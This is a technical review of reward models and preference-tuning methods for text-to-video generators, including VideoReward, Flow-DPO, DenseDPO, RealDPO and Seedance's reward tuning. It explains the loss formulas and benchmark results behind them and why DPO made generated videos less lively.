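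Training lowers the loss $-\log P$, where $P$ is the model's probability for the answer people gave. If they called the pair with scores 2 and 1 a tie, the loss is 0.55. It would fall to 0.41 if the scores were equal, so training pulls the two scores together. A plain Bradley–Terry model learns nothing from tied pairs, and Liu and colleagues found that it often gave the two videos in such a pair clearly different scores.

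The annotators had also given each video a mark from 1 to 5. Reward models trained on comparisons were more accurate than those trained on marks at every size of training set. Comparisons can record differences that marks miss, since two clips can both deserve a 4 even when one is visibly better.

### Accuracy on newer videos

To test reward models on recent generators, the group built VideoGen-RewardBench. It has 26,500 pairs of four- to six-second videos, made by 12 generators from 420 prompts. Annotators answered the same three questions and gave an overall preference. The table shows how often each reward model picked the video that people preferred, excluding ties. GenAI-Bench, an earlier benchmark, contains clips of about two seconds, mostly from older generators. LiFT and VisionReward are reward models from December 2024.

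| Reward model | GenAI-Bench, overall | RewardBench, overall | Visual quality | Motion quality | Text alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoScore | 71.7% | 50.2% | 47.7% | 51.1% | 50.3% |
| LiFT | 58.4% | 57.3% | 56.0% | 54.9% | 55.4% |
| VisionReward | 72.4% | 67.6% | 59.0% | 61.0% | 61.2% |
| VideoReward | 72.9% | 73.6% | 75.7% | 74.7% | 72.2% |

Less than a year after its release, VideoScore did well on older clips but no better than chance on newer ones. VideoReward has a similar limit with older clips, which looked so different from its training data that Liu and colleagues used only its text-alignment score on GenAI-Bench.

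The comparison in the last three columns is somewhat unfair to VideoScore and VisionReward, because the group used one combined score from each for all three questions. The overall column, where VideoReward leads VisionReward by six points, is a better guide.

Motion is hard to judge, as a test that counts ties shows. A program treats any pair with a small enough score difference as a tie, and chooses the cut-off that gives the highest accuracy. Random scores reached 59.1% on motion, which is possible only if the program calls nearly every pair a tie, so people must have seen no difference in motion in about 59% of the pairs. All three earlier reward models also scored 59%, no better than calling every pair a tie. A plain Bradley–Terry version of Liu and colleagues' model reached 59.4%, and VideoReward reached 66.0%.

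### Flow-DPO, term by term

InstructVideo and VADER train video generators by following the gradients of a reward model. Liu and colleagues judged that doing this with a vision-language reward model and a large video decoder would need more memory than GPUs offer without special engineering, so they used DPO, which was first developed for language models.

DPO starts from the exact solution of the fine-tuning objective, $\pi^*=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. Solving it for the reward gives

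$$r(c,x)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(x\mid c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)}+\beta\log Z(c)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when both videos answer the same prompt. Let $x^w$ be the preferred video, $x^l$ the rejected one and $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$. Putting this reward into the Bradley–Terry formula, with the generator being trained, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$, gives

$$P(x^w\succ x^l)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x^w\mid c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^w\mid c)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x^l\mid c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^l\mid c)}\right)$$

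Training adjusts the generator until this probability fits the labels, so the loop needs no separate reward model. (Here $\theta$ again stands for the generator's weights.)

As a stand-in for these probabilities, methods for diffusion models use the error in denoising the clip. Flow-DPO does this for flow matching. Take the clean latent $z$ of a video and some random noise $\epsilon$, and mix them as $z_t=(1-t)z+t\epsilon$, where $t$ runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (noise). The correct velocity is $v=\epsilon-z$. It points towards the noise, and generation follows it backwards. For the preferred video, define

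$$d^w=\|v^w-v_\theta(z^w_t,t)\|^2-\|v^w-v_{\mathrm{ref}}(z^w_t,t)\|^2$$

and define $d^l$ in the same way for the rejected one. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(-\frac{\beta}{2}\,(d^w-d^l)\right)\right]$$

- The first part of $d^w$ is the error of the generator being trained when it predicts the velocity for the preferred video.
- The second part is the reference model's error on the same input. A negative $d^w$ means that training has made the generator better than the reference at reconstructing the preferred video.
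- Subtracting $d^l$ rewards the generator for becoming relatively worse at reconstructing the rejected video.
- $\beta$ sets how much change is enough. With a large $\beta$, a small departure from the reference already satisfies the label. Liu and colleagues used 500.

At the start, the generator and the reference are identical, so both differences are zero and the loss is 0.69. If $d^w$ falls to −0.002 and $d^l$ rises to 0.002, the expression inside $\sigma$ is 1 and the loss drops to 0.31.

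The loss is the same if $d^w$ is 0.002 and $d^l$ is 0.006, even though the generator has then become worse at both videos, and more so at the rejected one. This may help explain why, as Liu and colleagues report, long training badly damaged the videos even as particular scores improved. They limited the damage by training only LoRA weights, and they suggest adding ordinary training on high-quality videos in future.

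Keeping $\beta$ constant also mattered. Earlier work on diffusion models uses the squared error in the predicted noise, which equals $(1-t)^2$ times the squared velocity error. Translating the earlier loss exactly would therefore replace $\beta$ with $\beta(1-t)^2$. At $t=0.9$, near the start of generation, that is one hundredth of $\beta$, so the generator has to move a hundred times as far to reach the same loss. Liu and colleagues found that this version led to reward hacking.

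### Two alternatives to DPO

The reward-weighted variant, Flow-RWR, keeps ordinary flow-matching training but multiplies each video's error by $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the video's reward. A video with a reward of 1 counts 7.4 times as much as one with a reward of −1. The generator imitates good videos more closely, but the loss has no term that pushes it away from bad ones.

Flow-NRG leaves the generator's weights alone and changes the velocity during generation:

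$$\tilde v=v-\gamma\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,\nabla r(z_t,c)$$

Here $\nabla r$ is the direction in which changing the latent raises the reward, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the steering. Because generation follows the velocity backwards, subtracting this gradient moves the video towards a higher reward. The factor $t/(1-t)$ is 9 at $t=0.9$ and 1 at $t=0.5$, so the steering is strongest while the latent is mostly noise.

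Getting this gradient from VideoReward takes a lot of compute because the model needs decoded frames. The group therefore built a second reward model from the first few layers of a video generator and trained it on noisy latents. They added the same noise to both videos in a pair and assumed that the preference still held. On prompts that demand complex scenes, steering with this model for motion alone beat the unsteered generator 74.6% of the time, compared with 38.6% for steering with a reward model trained only on clean latents.

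### What the tuned generator gained

Liu and colleagues tuned an internal research model with one billion parameters. They first relabelled the training pairs using the plain average of VideoReward's three scores, so the generator learned from the annotators' choices only indirectly, through the reward model. They also used VideoReward to evaluate the results. The first three columns of the table show how often it scored the tuned generator's video above the original's on prompts from VideoGen-Eval, a public collection. The last column shows the total score on VBench, an automatic benchmark with its own prompts and measures.

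| Generator | Visual quality | Motion quality | Text alignment | VBench total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 50% | 50% | 50% | 83.19 |
| Ordinary training on preferred videos | 61.3% | 76.1% | 46.4% | 82.31 |
| Flow-RWR | 59.1% | 69.7% | 48.4% | 82.27 |
| Flow-DPO with $\beta(1-t)^2$ | 88.4% | 91.2% | 28.1% | 80.90 |
| Flow-DPO with constant $\beta$ | 91.0% | 81.0% | 68.3% | 83.41 |

Using one reward model for both labels and scoring makes the comparison between training methods fair, since they all optimize for the same target. Flow-DPO with a constant $\beta$ clearly wins that comparison. The win rates are much weaker evidence of how viewers would react. On VBench, the best version gained only 0.22 points in total, as its semantic score rose from 78.46 to 80.26 and its quality score fell from 84.37 to 84.19.

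To check this result, two annotators compared videos that the tuned and original generators had made from the same VideoGen-Eval prompts and random seeds, and a third annotator settled disagreements. Liu and colleagues report that these judgements confirmed the gains from Flow-DPO. They also warn that VideoReward can keep giving high scores to videos that people find markedly worse, so human checks remain necessary during longer training.

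### Can one weighted score stand for preference?

This generator was trained on an average that weights the three scores equally, but nobody measured whether viewers consider them equally important. For the prompt about the woman pouring water, clip A might be beautifully lit and show every object in the prompt, but the water hardly moves. Clip B might be plainer, but the water pours convincingly.

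| | Visual quality | Motion quality | Text alignment | Equal weights | Half the weight on motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A | 1.2 | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Clip B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.53 |

Clip A wins with equal weights, but clip B wins when motion gets half the weight and the other two get a quarter each. The ranking flips once the motion weight passes 0.385, slightly above the one third it has under equal weights. Flow-DPO uses only the ranking, so this small change reverses the training signal for the pair, and the generator learns to imitate clip B and avoid clip A.

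The equal weighting also depends on the validation set, because Liu and colleagues rescaled each score by how much it varied across those videos before averaging. If the 12 generators had differed less in sharpness, a given difference in sharpness would have counted for more.

Their tests of Flow-NRG show how strongly the weights affect actual videos. The percentages are again win rates over the unsteered generator, measured with VideoReward.

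| Weights (visual : motion : text) | Visual quality | Motion quality | Text alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 : 0 : 1 | 60.6% | 46.5% | 70.4% |
| 0.1 : 0.1 : 0.8 | 66.5% | 63.7% | 60.9% |
| 0.1 : 0.1 : 0.6 | 68.9% | 67.6% | 53.3% |
| 0.5 : 0.5 : 0 | 86.4% | 93.2% | 26.7% |

When text alignment has no weight, the videos score higher on VideoReward's measures of visual and motion quality but match the prompt less well in about three out of four comparisons. Liu and colleagues present this as an advantage because users can choose their own balance. The trade-off also weakens the case that a single average represents what people want. The best evidence for the average is that it predicts overall preference with 73.6% accuracy, which makes it useful for summarizing results across many pairs but unreliable for deciding close ones.

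### Reasoning before scoring

Later work has questioned how VideoReward reaches its scores. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Think, then Score* that a model trained only on labels of which video won may rely on superficial features that happen to correlate with winning. Their reward model, DeScore, first writes an analysis of the video. A separate scoring component, trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, then produces a score from the video, the prompt and the analysis. In the first stage of training, the researchers randomly hid the analysis so that the scoring component couldn't rely on it alone. In the second, reinforcement learning improved the analyses while the Bradley–Terry loss kept the scores calibrated.

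DeScore agreed with human judgements on 76.8% of untied pairs from VideoGen-RewardBench, compared with 72.2% for VideoReward. The comparison appears to cover only text alignment, because 72.2% is VideoReward's result for that question. DeScore's training data is consistent with this, since people judged its 22,000 pairs on how well objects, movement, setting, style and camera work match the prompt. The comparison therefore doesn't show that DeScore is better at judging whether movement looks natural.

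It is also a larger model, with eight billion parameters to VideoReward's two billion. Wang and colleagues' ablations are more informative because they keep the size fixed. In the first training stage, adding the written analysis raised accuracy from 58.9% to 65.4%, and randomly hiding it added another 1.8 points. When the second stage used reinforcement learning without the Bradley–Terry loss, final accuracy was 64.8%, twelve points below the full method.

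The evidence for better generators is weaker. Tuning Wan2.1, an open video model, with DeScore and Flow-DPO raised its VBench score for aesthetic quality from 0.547 to 0.615 and its score for dynamic degree from 0.527 to 0.542. These scores are computed automatically, whereas the accuracy figures are based on human labels.

### Disagreement between raters

A reward model that gives one number per question also hides differences between people. *Aligning Human Sense* (Zhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proposes predicting a distribution of scores for each video instead. In Video-Bench, where four people rate every video, the paper classed 43% of the samples for motion effects and 29% of the samples for actions as having low agreement.

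Their first step, however, removes much of this disagreement. They train a scoring model on the videos where the raters agreed, then use its output to replace the ratings where the raters disagreed. For example, if two people give a clip 1, two give it 3, and the model outputs 2.2, the label becomes 2.2, even though no rater gave that score.

The reward model then learns partly through the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another. The target distribution puts all its probability on the single corrected label, which is 2.2 in the example. Predicting 1 and 3 with equal probability describes the raters perfectly but is at a distance of 1.0 from the target, while predicting 2.2 with certainty has a distance of zero. The method is therefore better understood as a way of cleaning noisy labels than as a model of differing tastes.

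Cleaning may still help. Accuracy on untied pairs rose from 80.3% to 83.3% for actions and from 86.4% to 87.9% for motion effects. But the test used only 100 pairs. The percentages are consistent with 66 of them being untied, which would make the gains two pairs and one pair, respectively. The group reports only automatic scores for the tuned generators. Wan2.1's average rose from 68.2 with the uncleaned reward to 69.6 with the full method.

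One of their findings seems to contradict Liu and colleagues. As they added noisier data, the results of training on comparisons worsened more than those of training on individual ratings. The conflict probably comes from how the comparisons were made. Liu and colleagues' annotators watched two videos and chose between them. Video-Bench supplies individual ratings, and a comparison derived from two ratings can contain the errors of both.

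### Doing without new labels

Collecting hundreds of thousands of judgements is expensive, and VideoScore's results show how quickly they can become outdated. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) instead takes its reward from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an existing vision-language model whose weights stay frozen. Training works as follows:

1. A language model splits a video's caption into elements such as objects, actions and their relations, and turns them into yes-or-no questions about text alignment, physical plausibility and visual quality.
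2. The frozen model writes reference answers with explanations. For physics and visual quality, it bases them on a real video with the same caption, and the pipeline keeps only samples for which every answer is "yes".
3. The generator makes its own video from the caption.
4. The program measures how probable the frozen model finds each word of the reference answers when it is shown the generated video. For physics and visual quality, it sees the real video as well.
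5. Gradients run back through the frozen model, the decoder and the last few denoising steps to make those answers more probable.

Like InstructVideo and VADER, the method uses reward gradients, but with a far more detailed signal than one score per frame. It needs captioned real videos (5,077 in this case) but no preference labels. A simpler version that checked only whether the video matched the prompt gave the generator less information about what to correct and was easier to exploit.

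*Diffusion-DRF* reports a score of 55.38 on VBench-2.0, another automatic benchmark, with Wan2.1 as the generator. That is 2.39 points higher than the untuned model and 1.83 points higher than a version tuned with VideoReward. These scores don't establish that viewers would prefer the videos. The method also depends entirely on what the frozen model can detect. If it misses a glass passing through someone's fingers, it will still answer "yes" to the question about physics, and the generator will get no signal to correct the mistake.

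## DenseDPO: why preference training made videos slower

Video generators make many of their worst mistakes when things move. A spinning dancer, for example, may grow a third arm. A nearly still clip therefore tends to look more consistent than a lively one from the same generator. Averaged image scores favoured still clips because of how they were calculated. *DenseDPO* (Wu, Kag and colleagues, 2025) traced a similar problem to human annotators, who often chose the slower video when they compared whole videos. DPO then trained the generator on those choices, so it produced less motion.

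### Measuring consistency and motion

The usual evidence on this comes from *VBench* (2023), which scores different aspects of a video separately. Its extended version, *VBench++* (2024), describes five measures of how a video behaves over time:

- Subject consistency: whether the main person, animal or object keeps its appearance throughout.
- Background consistency: the same for the scene.
- Temporal flickering: how stable small details are from frame to frame. A higher score means less flicker.
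- Motion smoothness: how well the movement fits what a frame-interpolation model, which fills in missing frames, has learned about natural motion.
- Dynamic degree: how much movement there is, which the benchmark estimates with RAFT, a network that tracks how far each part of the picture shifts between frames.

A clip that repeats one frame can do well on all of these except dynamic degree, and *VBench++* includes that measure for this reason. Scores that Li and colleagues collected from papers on post-training show how little smoothness reveals about the amount of movement:

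| Method | Generator | Motion smoothness | Dynamic degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| MotionAgent | Stable Video Diffusion | 98.9 | 16.7 |
| MoAlign | CogVideoX, 2B | 98.4 | 42.2 |
| Self-paced GRPO | Wan2.1, 14B | 98.4 | 52.8 |
| LTD | Wan2.1 | 98.4 | 68.1 |
| PRFL | Wan2.1, 14B | 98.1 | 84.7 |
| MoGAN | Wan2.1, 1.3B | 98.6 | 96.0 |

Li and colleagues warn against reading such a table as a ranking. The papers used different generators, video lengths and sampling budgets, and sometimes different prompts under the same benchmark name. MoAlign's low dynamic degree may be due more to its generator or prompts than to its training method. The table does show that methods can score 98.4 on smoothness while producing very different amounts of motion.

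*MoGAN* (2025) averages smoothness and dynamic degree into one motion score, so static videos lose points. For the three methods with a smoothness of 98.4, the scores are 70.3, 75.6 and 83.3. Because smoothness hardly varies, the order depends almost entirely on dynamic degree.

### How annotators' choices slow a generator

In ordinary DPO for video, the generator makes two clips for a prompt from independent random noise. The early denoising steps largely settle the layout and large-scale movement, so the two clips can differ greatly in both. Annotators often choose a clean but almost static clip over one that shows the requested action with a distorted limb or some flicker.

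A preference label doesn't record why the annotator picked a clip. DPO therefore trains the generator towards everything that distinguishes the preferred clip from the rejected one, including slower motion. If slower clips win often enough, the generator's videos become slower.

Wu and colleagues tested this on an internal text-to-video model, a flow-matching transformer that makes five-second clips. They generated two clips for each of 30,000 prompts, collected human labels, and removed ties, which left about 10,000 pairs. On MotionBench, their set of 419 prompts about people and animals in action, tuning on these pairs raised subject consistency from 88.2 to 91.5 and lowered dynamic degree from 83.7 to 72.6.

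Part of the bias probably comes from the criteria these annotators were given, which were text alignment, visual quality and temporal consistency, and did not include the amount of motion. In their guidelines for VideoReward, by contrast, Liu and colleagues told annotators to mark down still scenes.

A test of two reward models fits this explanation. Wu and colleagues took 10,000 generated videos, made a frozen copy of each by repeating one frame, and scored both versions with each model. VisionReward scored the frozen copy higher in 68% to 71% of cases, depending on which frame was repeated, while VideoReward did so in only 18% to 20%. They attribute the difference to how the models combine their separate scores. VisionReward learns its weights from people's overall choices, in which more object movement counted against a video, whereas VideoReward takes a plain average. The annotation guidelines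 may also have contributed. A frozen copy is an extreme case, so a model that scores it lower could still score a slow walk above a fast one.

### Two clips from one real video

The remedy is to compare clips that already share their motion. Like InstructVideo, DenseDPO starts from partly noised real footage, but it uses the footage to make pairs for people to judge:

1. Take a real video $x$ and its caption.
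2. Choose a noise level $\eta$ between 0.65 and 0.8, and mix the video with two different samples of random noise:

$$x^A=(1-\eta)\,x+\eta\,\epsilon^A,\qquad x^B=(1-\eta)\,x+\eta\,\epsilon^B$$

3. Let the generator denoise both mixtures, guided by the caption.
4. Ask annotators to compare the results one second at a time.
5. Fine-tune the generator on those labels.

With 40 denoising steps and $\eta=0.75$, the generator skips the first ten steps and runs the remaining 30. The remaining traces of the real video determine the broad movement in both clips, while the different noise in each changes details such as hands and faces. Both clips therefore move in much the same way, so neither can be preferred for moving less.

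Both clips need the same $\eta$. When the two clips had different amounts of guidance from the real video, annotators usually preferred the one with more. The DPO loss then fell quickly during training, but the videos did not improve. Wu and colleagues suspect that the generator had learned to detect statistical traces of the noise level.

DenseDPO first tests training on such pairs with one label per clip, a version called StructuralDPO. This kept more of the motion than ordinary DPO but gave worse visual quality and text alignment. One reason is that the pairs are less varied. Another is that the two clips share large areas that both render correctly, but the DPO loss still pushes the generator away from the whole losing clip. If the generator's errors in those shared areas are larger for the losing clip, the push away from that clip dominates and the generator gets worse at things it was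 doing well.

The group checked this premise on the image generator Flux-dev. They blurred a central patch covering 6.25% of each of 5,195 real images and measured the generator's error outside the patch. The error there was higher than for the unblurred images and grew with the strength of the blur. This supports the explanation, but they didn't repeat the measurement on video. *Temporal Concentration from Rollout Errors* (2026) gives a related warning that aggressive preference updates can damage frames that were already correct.

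### One label per second

Suppose annotators compare two five-second clips of a gymnast. In clip A, her face is clear throughout, but from the fourth second one arm merges with her body. In clip B, her face is smeared for the first three seconds and then becomes clear.

| Second | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better clip | A | A | A | B | B |
| Segment label | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
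| Label implied by "A is better" | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

A whole-clip vote for A wrongly marks A as better in the last two seconds, so the generator learns to reproduce the merged arm and avoid clip B's correct one. If the annotators call the pair a tie, the developers discard it and lose five usable judgements. In over 60% of the pairs with segment labels, each clip was better than the other for at least one second.

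DenseDPO applies the Flow-DPO loss to each segment that has a winner:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{f\in K}\log\sigma\!\left(-\frac{\beta}{2}\,l_f\,\big(d^A_f-d^B_f\big)\right)$$

- $K$ is the set of segments with a winner, so tied segments have no effect.
- $l_f$ is the label for segment $f$, either +1 for A or −1 for B.
- $d^A_f$ and $d^B_f$ are the same differences from the reference model's error as in Flow-DPO, measured on segment $f$ of each clip.
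- $\beta$ is 500, as in Liu and colleagues' work.

(The paper's main equation adds up the segments inside a single $\sigma$, but its pseudocode and training notes describe the average given here.)

As before, the loss starts at 0.69. Suppose the generator improves on clip A relative to clip B by the same amount in every second, so that $d^A_f-d^B_f=-0.004$ throughout. With a whole-clip label for A, the loss falls to 0.31. With segment labels, the first three seconds each give 0.31 and the last two each give 1.31, so the average loss is 0.71, slightly above where it started.

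If the generator instead moves towards A in the first three seconds and towards B in the last two, by 0.004 each time, it follows the better part of each clip and the segment loss is 0.31. The whole-clip loss only falls to 0.60, because it averages the errors over time first and most of the change cancels out.

To test how much the discarded information matters, Wu and colleagues also trained a model after reducing each pair's segment labels to one label by majority vote. On VideoJAM-bench, a set of 128 prompts with difficult motion, this model scored 0.342 on VisionReward's measure of visual quality, about the same as StructuralDPO (0.341) and below DenseDPO (0.376). The gain therefore seems to come from keeping the labels separate, not from annotators judging short segments more carefully.

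Segment length matters less. In a smaller trial with 5,000 pairs, half-second segments did about as well as one-second ones but took twice as much labelling, and two-second segments did somewhat worse.

### What DenseDPO gained

For DenseDPO, annotators labelled 10,000 of the 30,000 StructuralDPO pairs. The paper describes this as a third of the labelled data, which is correct if you count videos, but each five-second pair needs five one-second judgements, or 50,000 in total. Wu and colleagues estimate that annotation took about the same time for both methods. Over 80% of the pairs labelled by segment had at least one segment with a winner, while only about a third of the pairs with whole-clip labels had a winner.

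The table gives VBench scores. All columns but the last are for MotionBench.

| Generator | Subject consistency | Motion smoothness | Dynamic degree | Dynamic degree, VideoJAM-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 88.2 | 93.6 | 83.7 | 84.2 |
| Ordinary DPO | 91.5 | 97.4 | 72.6 | 80.3 |
| StructuralDPO | 91.0 | 97.1 | 80.0 | 84.7 |
| DenseDPO | 91.6 | 97.3 | 84.7 | 85.4 |

DenseDPO matches the consistency and smoothness of ordinary DPO without its loss of motion. It adds little motion beyond what the original model had, as expected from training pairs that hold motion constant. A developer whose generator is already too static would need a different method to increase motion.

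In a human study on the VideoJAM-bench prompts, participants preferred DenseDPO to StructuralDPO on text alignment, visual quality, temporal consistency and dynamic degree. They saw considerably more motion in DenseDPO's videos than in ordinary DPO's, and rated the two methods about equal on the other three aspects. These results support the automatic scores by showing that viewers noticed the difference.

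Fine-tuning the entire model still made training unstable and led to reward hacking, so the group relied on LoRA and early stopping.

### Replacing the annotators

Short segments are also easier for an automatic judge to compare. Wu and colleagues showed frames from both clips to OpenAI's o3, a general reasoning model that accepts images, and asked which clip had fewer visible errors. They asked twice, swapping the order of the clips, and counted contradictory answers as ties. The table shows agreement with human labels, excluding pairs that people called ties.

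| Judge | One-second segments | Five-second videos |
|---|---|---|
| VideoScore | 61.2% | 51.2% |
| VideoReward | 71.9% | 59.7% |
| VisionReward | 72.5% | 62.1% |
| o3, whole video at once | – | 53.5% |
| o3, majority vote over segments | 70.0% | 70.6% |

o3 did little better than chance on whole videos, but splitting the videos and counting votes raised its accuracy by 17 points, which put it above the specialised reward models. VideoReward scored 59.7%, well below the 73.6% it reached on its own benchmark, probably because clips from one real video resemble each other more than clips from different generators do.

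The group then used o3 to label pairs made from all 55,000 of their videos and trained DenseDPO on those labels. On VisionReward, the resulting model scored 0.672 for dynamic degree, compared with 0.680 using human labels, and 0.598 for temporal consistency, compared with 0.632. The automatic labels came close, but they needed 5.5 times as many videos. o3 also failed to interpret complex actions such as cartwheels and playing tennis, where accurate labels matter most for motion. A one-second clip is too short to show such an action in full.

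### RealDPO: real footage as the winner

DenseDPO never includes the real video in its preference comparisons. In *RealDPO*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) use the real video as the preferred example. They argue that all of a generator's attempts at difficult human movement may be bad, leaving annotators nothing good to choose.

RealAction-5K is a set of stock clips of everyday activities such as eating, walking and sport. A vision-language model and then human checkers filtered the clips, and another model wrote captions. For each caption, CogVideoX-5B, an open generator that animates a starting image, made three clips from different noise. Each generated clip was then paired with the real video as the losing example. The method needs no preference labels or reward model because the real video is always treated as the better one.

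Cheng and colleagues also let the reference model follow the generator during training:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\leftarrow 0.996\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}+0.004\,\theta$$

If the generator stopped changing, the reference would close half the gap between them in about 173 such updates. A moving reference lets the generator move further from its starting point than a frozen one would.

Ten people rated the results on 18 test cases, and VBench measured dynamic degree on the same cases:

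| Generator | Overall quality | Motion quality | Dynamic degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 65.6 | 65.6 | 55.6 |
| Ordinary training on the real clips | 58.2 | 59.1 | 66.7 |
| LiFT | 67.3 | 65.0 | 38.9 |
| DPO with VideoReward | 61.0 | 57.2 | 50.0 |
| RealDPO | 73.3 | 71.0 | 55.6 |

The paper calls the human scores win rates, but win rates among five methods would average 50%, and the overall scores here average 65%. They seem to be average ratings on the study's five-point scale, converted to percentages. If so, RealDPO scored 3.7 out of 5 overall and the original model 3.3. The dynamic-degree scores are all multiples of 1/18, which suggests that each is the share of 18 clips that moved enough. RealDPO and the original model would then have ten such clips each, and DPO with VideoReward nine. A difference of one clip is not evidence of a slowdown, though LiFT's count of seven is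 more suggestive.

DenseDPO assumes that the real video shows a good example of the requested motion, and that the generator can render that motion well enough for one attempt to be better than another. Wu and colleagues therefore removed slow-motion, time-lapse and aerial shots from their collection. If they had kept the slow-motion shots, both clips in each pair made from them would have been slow.

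RealDPO makes the stronger assumption that the real video is better than the generated one in every way the loss can detect. This is reasonable for details such as the number of fingers on a hand. But a real clip also differs in lighting, camera work, compression and whatever the caption left out, and DPO treats all of these differences as part of what people prefer. Wu and colleagues' trouble with unequal noise levels suggests that a generator can exploit such differences without producing better motion. The human ratings are some evidence that RealDPO avoided this, but they cover only 18 cases.

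Li and colleagues' DF-DPO matches each pair more closely. It also uses a real video as the winner, but the loser is a copy of that video edited to add spatial or temporal errors. The two videos therefore share lighting and camera work, although the artificial errors may not resemble the generator's own. Whether real winners help is also uncertain. In *Temporal Concentration from Rollout Errors*, adding ground-truth videos to DPO raised a forensic authenticity score from 0.810 to 0.815 on one set of motion prompts but lowered subject consistency from 0.927 to 0.919.

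### When less motion is an improvement

RealDPO's results also show that dynamic degree should not be maximised on its own. Ordinary training on real clips produced the most motion and the lowest overall rating. RAFT measures how far pixels move between frames, so flailing limbs and a shaking background can count as motion.

*FlowMo* (2025), a method that steers generation towards coherent motion without retraining, raised smoothness from 96.4 to 98.6 on one generator but lowered dynamic degree from 83.2 to 82.0. The paper attributes the drop to the removal of spurious motion. In *Epipolar Geometry Improves Video Generation Models* (2025), training for consistent three-dimensional geometry lowered dynamic degree from 0.751 to 0.710, but human evaluators preferred the resulting motion.

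A small fall may therefore mean only that the generator's videos have stopped shaking. The eleven-point fall under ordinary DPO is harder to explain this way, because DenseDPO matched its smoothness and consistency without losing motion.

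## Seedance 1.0 and DanceGRPO: reinforcement learning on large video models

DenseDPO and RealDPO train a generator on a fixed set of comparisons. Two ByteDance projects instead scored new videos from the generator throughout training. *Seedance 1.0* (Gao, Guo et al., 2025) describes the training of a commercial generator of the same name, released in June 2025. *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu et al., 2025) introduced a research method a month earlier. Five of DanceGRPO's eleven authors also worked on Seedance 1.0, but Seedance 1.0 was not trained with GRPO.

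### Seedance's three reward models

Seedance 1.0 consists of a base model, which generates video at 480p, and a refiner, which upscales it to 720p or 1080p. ByteDance tuned both with rewards after pre-training and supervised fine-tuning on hand-picked clips. It had already tried to make the generated videos less static by removing mostly static clips from the training data and later favouring clips with more motion.

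Three reward models score the videos:

- The foundational model judges whether a video matches its prompt and whether bodies and objects hold their shape.
- The motion model favours larger, livelier movement and fewer visual errors.
- The aesthetic model judges keyframes, a few stills taken from the clip.

Like HPSv2, the aesthetic model evaluates only still images, so on its own it would not penalize a frozen clip. The motion model compensates for this.

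To collect training data, Seedance's annotators considered one quality at a time and picked the best and worst of several videos. The best video also had to be at least as good as the worst in every other respect. VideoReward's annotators had no such rule, so a video could win on motion and lose on sharpness. Seedance's rule keeps the reward models from learning that good motion comes with a poor picture. But it also means the winner on motion is often the sharper video, so the motion model could learn to recognise sharpness instead.

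### How the scores change the generator

ByteDance calls its method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), but training maximises the combined reward directly. This appears to be the reward-gradient approach of InstructVideo and VADER on a much larger scale. The program denoises a video until it is clean enough to judge, then predicts the finished result in one jump. In the notation of Flow-DPO, that prediction is

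$$\hat z = z_t - t\,v_\theta(z_t,t)$$

The reward models score the predicted video, and training adjusts the video model's parameters to raise the combined score. For the refiner, the combined score is a weighted sum of the separate scores. Gao and colleagues don't publish the weights in this sum, although different weights can reverse which of two videos scores higher, as the VideoReward example showed.

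ByteDance applied reward tuning to the accelerated refiner, which needs few denoising steps. The tuning can therefore correct faults that the acceleration introduces.

The team also alternated between training the generator and the reward models over several rounds. As the generator changes, it starts to make videos unlike those in the reward models' training data. New comparisons that include such videos can correct the reward models before the next round. Gao and colleagues report that this alternation raised the limit on what reward tuning could achieve and was more stable than updating the reward models continuously.

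### Evidence from a commercial model

The published evidence for Seedance's reward tuning consists of reward curves and sample frames. All the curves rise steadily, which is expected because training maximises those same rewards. The frames look better after each stage of training, but they are selected examples. Gao and colleagues also say, without giving figures, that directly maximising the rewards was more efficient and effective than DPO, PPO (an older form of reinforcement learning) and GRPO.

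The human evaluations compare Seedance with other companies' products. In June 2025, Seedance led the public rankings of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company. It scored 1314 to 1253 for Google's Veo 3 in text-to-video, and 1365 to 1240 in image-to-video. On the usual Elo scale, viewers would prefer Seedance about 59% of the time in text-to-video and 67% in image-to-video. The products differ in data, size and design, so the rankings cannot isolate the effect of reward tuning. Measuring that effect would require a blind comparison of the same generator before and after tuning.

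ByteDance has since extended the approach. *Seedance 1.5 pro* (2025) describes rewards for audio as well as motion and appearance, and reward training that is nearly three times faster. *Seedance 2.0* (2026) reports that evaluators tried to tell generated clips from real ones, and that the results informed further aesthetic tuning. In April 2026, the model also led the text-to-video ranking on Arena by 79 points. That ranking again compares products, using users' votes between two anonymous videos.

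OpenAI's safety documents for Sora offer less detail about training. The contents page of the *Sora 2 System Card* lists data filtering, safeguards, red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful output) and safety evaluations, but no section on reward tuning. The model-data section of the *Sora System Card*, for the first version, says Sora was inspired by large language models and their training on internet-scale data. None of this shows whether OpenAI tuned Sora with rewards. Similarly, neither Veo's place in a ranking nor ByteDance's account of its own model shows how Google trained Veo.

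### GRPO, step by step

Researchers first used GRPO on language models. *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models* (2025) classes it as a variant of PPO. PPO trains an extra network, the value function, to predict the score an output should get, and rewards the model for beating the prediction. GRPO removes this network and instead compares each output's score with those of other outputs for the same prompt. It still needs a source of scores, such as a learned reward model.

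In DanceGRPO, training on one prompt works as follows:

1. The generator makes a group of $G$ videos.
2. A reward model gives each video a score $r_i$.
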